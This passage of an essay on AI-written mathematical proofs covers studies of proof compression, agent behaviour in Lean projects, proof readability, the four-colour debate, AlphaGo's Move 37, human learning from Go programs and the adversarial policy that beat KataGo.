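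Aryal measures compression in bits, where one bit means halving the length. Naming both arguments saves log₂(80/48) = 0.74 bits, and naming only *A* saves log₂(80/64) = 0.32. An author who named only *A* would have realised 0.32/0.74, or 44%, of the available compression. These are the results for whole collections of proofs:

| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
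| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| An AI-written proof about sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The second column is the fairer comparison. Lean users can call automatic procedures to prove routine steps, and these procedures generate long, repetitive arguments that no author could have shortened by giving part of them a name. OpenAI's proofs call these procedures about five times as often as Mathlib's do.

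AI systems also name many intermediate claims that don't shorten the proof. Naming a claim that is used only once makes a proof two steps longer. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

The differences are real but have little effect on proof length. If every repetition worth naming had a name, OpenAI's proofs would be about 5% shorter on average, and Mathlib's less than 1% shorter. The pattern may not extend beyond individual proofs. When Aryal treated a project's separate lemmas as the named units, OpenAI's projects did not differ significantly from Mathlib's (p = 0.11).

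### Which step to take next

An author's choice of what to work on may reveal more about how they see a proof. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine large projects in which people had built Lean proofs together. At each saved version, they asked an AI agent to "take the next step" and compared its changes with what the human authors did next.

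Lean authors can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and come back to it later. The agents went straight for these markers:

| Author | Changes to definitions with a marked gap | Changes unconnected to any other change | Definitions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 38% | 4,913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 77% | 408 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 618 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 82% | 57 |

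People often changed several connected definitions at once. They worked more on the densely connected middle of a proof, where intermediate lemmas link basic facts to the final theorem, while the agents worked more on the edges. The agents also tended to choose proofs to which a language model would assign low probability, and they rewrote them in a more predictable style.

The agents responded to surface markers, a little like the novices who sorted physics problems by springs and slopes, while people seem to have followed the structure of the argument. But Gyevnár and DeDeo accept that the agents read such a brief instruction reasonably, because the markers are the only explicit statement of what remains to be done. The people also knew their own plans. A human newcomer given the same instruction might have started with the marked gaps too, but the study didn't test this. Stronger models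 have also appeared since the study.

### Claims that nobody can reuse

In Lean, an author can prove an intermediate fact as a separate lemma or inside a longer proof, where no other proof can cite it. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted these inline claims in three human-written libraries, including Mathlib, and four AI-written ones. The human-written libraries had between 0.21 and 0.64 per theorem and the AI-written ones between 0.81 and 3.22. In the AI-written libraries, 14–37% of declarations were also private, meaning other files cannot use them, compared with 1–4% in the human-written libraries.

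In the two AI-written libraries with the most inline claims, at least half of the text belongs to declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with about a third in Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino describe chains of lemmas in which each lemma leads only to the next, so the author has split a long argument into pieces without finding parts that other arguments could use.

Part of the difference comes from what the libraries are for. Mathlib's contributors also keep an archive of one-off proofs that nobody intends to build on. These have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about the same as the AI-written libraries with the fewest such claims. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the whole difference.

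### Why length and reuse are poor measures of concepts

Aryal's measure counts two arguments as a repetition only if they are identical. Suppose a proof shows that 4 + 6 is even and later that 8 + 12 is even, each time by splitting the numbers into pairs. A mathematician would notice that the sum of any two even numbers is even, and prove it once. The measure does not count the two arguments as repetition that could be compressed, because their numbers differ. A general lemma of this kind is much closer to a concept than a repeated block of text, and Aryal acknowledges that nobody has yet measured such lemmas on this scale.

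Naming something can be useful even when it doesn't save space. In Mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims within proofs are used exactly once, so they don't shorten the proof, but many presumably help readers see what a group of steps achieves. The same could be true of some of the "wasted" claims in OpenAI's proofs, although many of them state a single piece of arithmetic that an automatic procedure then settles.

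A high score wouldn't prove much about human understanding, because an AI system could build a library of short, heavily reused lemmas that correspond to nothing a mathematician recognises. Its proofs would compress well and still be unreadable. A low score doesn't establish ontology mismatch either, because someone with ordinary concepts can organise a proof badly. Researchers would have to ask mathematicians to read AI-written proofs to find out whether the units in them are meaningful to people, and none of these three studies included that step.

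### The case for digestion

Torres recounts that on the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terry Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The first was a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids. The second was a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and the third was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. On this view, someone still has to turn a verified proof into something that people can understand and use.

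Some benefits of a proof don't depend on people understanding it. Every published result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem as soon as the proof was known to be correct. But the Lean code covers only the zeta function and a family of close relatives called Dirichlet *L*-functions. Mathematicians would like to know whether the method works for broader families, but they have little basis for a guess if they don't know why it works. A model could attempt the extension and Lean could check the result, but even if the proof was correct, people still wouldn't know why the new theorem was true.

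That would miss the purpose of mathematics, according to the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage. Persiflage (2026) was delighted by the news, but tells students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something "by button pressing".

### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

Philosophers argued about whether people must be able to follow a proof long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof is something a mathematician can survey from beginning to end. He argued that accepting this one meant relying on something like an experiment and changing the meaning of "proof". Paul Teller replied that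 people need to survey a proof only to check it, so one they can check in another way is still a proof in the ordinary sense.

Teller's reply fits the Riemann case well. Mathematicians quickly accepted that the theorem was true, and most of the remaining complaints were about what they couldn't learn from it. William Thurston made the same point about the four-colour theorem in 1994, writing that the controversy had less to do with doubts about the result than with a desire to understand it.

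Readability doesn't make a proof correct either. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An overseer choosing between the two documents would have done better to trust the one from Alpöge's announcement, even though nobody could read it.

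The expanded lengths of Mathlib's entries suggest that even a proof nobody wants to understand needs some large units, such as lemmas. Aryal describes an extreme example by the logician George Boolos, an argument that takes a few pages with a handful of lemmas. Without them, it would be too long to write down in the physical universe, so no computer could check it.

### Move 37

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The name comes from a March 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one.

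In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often use this move, called a shoulder hit, but usually closer to the edge. Playing it on the fifth line so early in the game seemed to give the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

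Everyone who commented on the move knew what a shoulder hit was, but not that one could work there. This was again a familiar concept in an unfamiliar place. If a panel of professionals had rated AlphaGo's moves one at a time, their ratings might well have trained the program not to play this one.

Two games later, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo evaluated the position wrongly and played several bad moves. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strangest choices would have been wrong about these. Professional intuition and faith in the machine were both unreliable guides to which odd moves were good. The results of the games settled which moves were good, as the kernel did for the Riemann proof, but only afterwards.

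### What professionals learned from the machines

Professional Go players have since had years to study such programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

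Players might have improved because they understood the game better or because they memorised the program's moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim, 2025) found that the improvement was greatest early in the game. Early positions recur often enough to be worth memorising, so this fits memorisation at least as well as understanding. Both studies used a program to judge the moves, so a player who copied one of the program's mistakes would seem to have improved. Schut and colleagues had the same problem when they scored grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero.

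The timing of the improvement suggests that access to a program's analysis helped players. From 2016, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but couldn't query the program. In late 2017, volunteers released Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could run. Players soon had tools that showed its estimated chance of winning after each possible move and the continuation it predicted. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared the two periods and concluded that players learned more when they could see the analysis behind the program's choices than when they could see only the moves.

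This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach people a model's concepts, but the comparison is confounded. By the time the tools arrived, players had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's games. The tools let players try any move in any position and see the reply within seconds, but they didn't provide explanations. Players had to work out why a move was good from Leela Zero's numbers and sequences of moves, and they could do so because they already had most of the relevant concepts.

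A player can improve by studying with a Go program and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by tricking it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, so the mistake was easy to understand once pointed out. Yet professionals had studied with programs like KataGo for years without exposing it.
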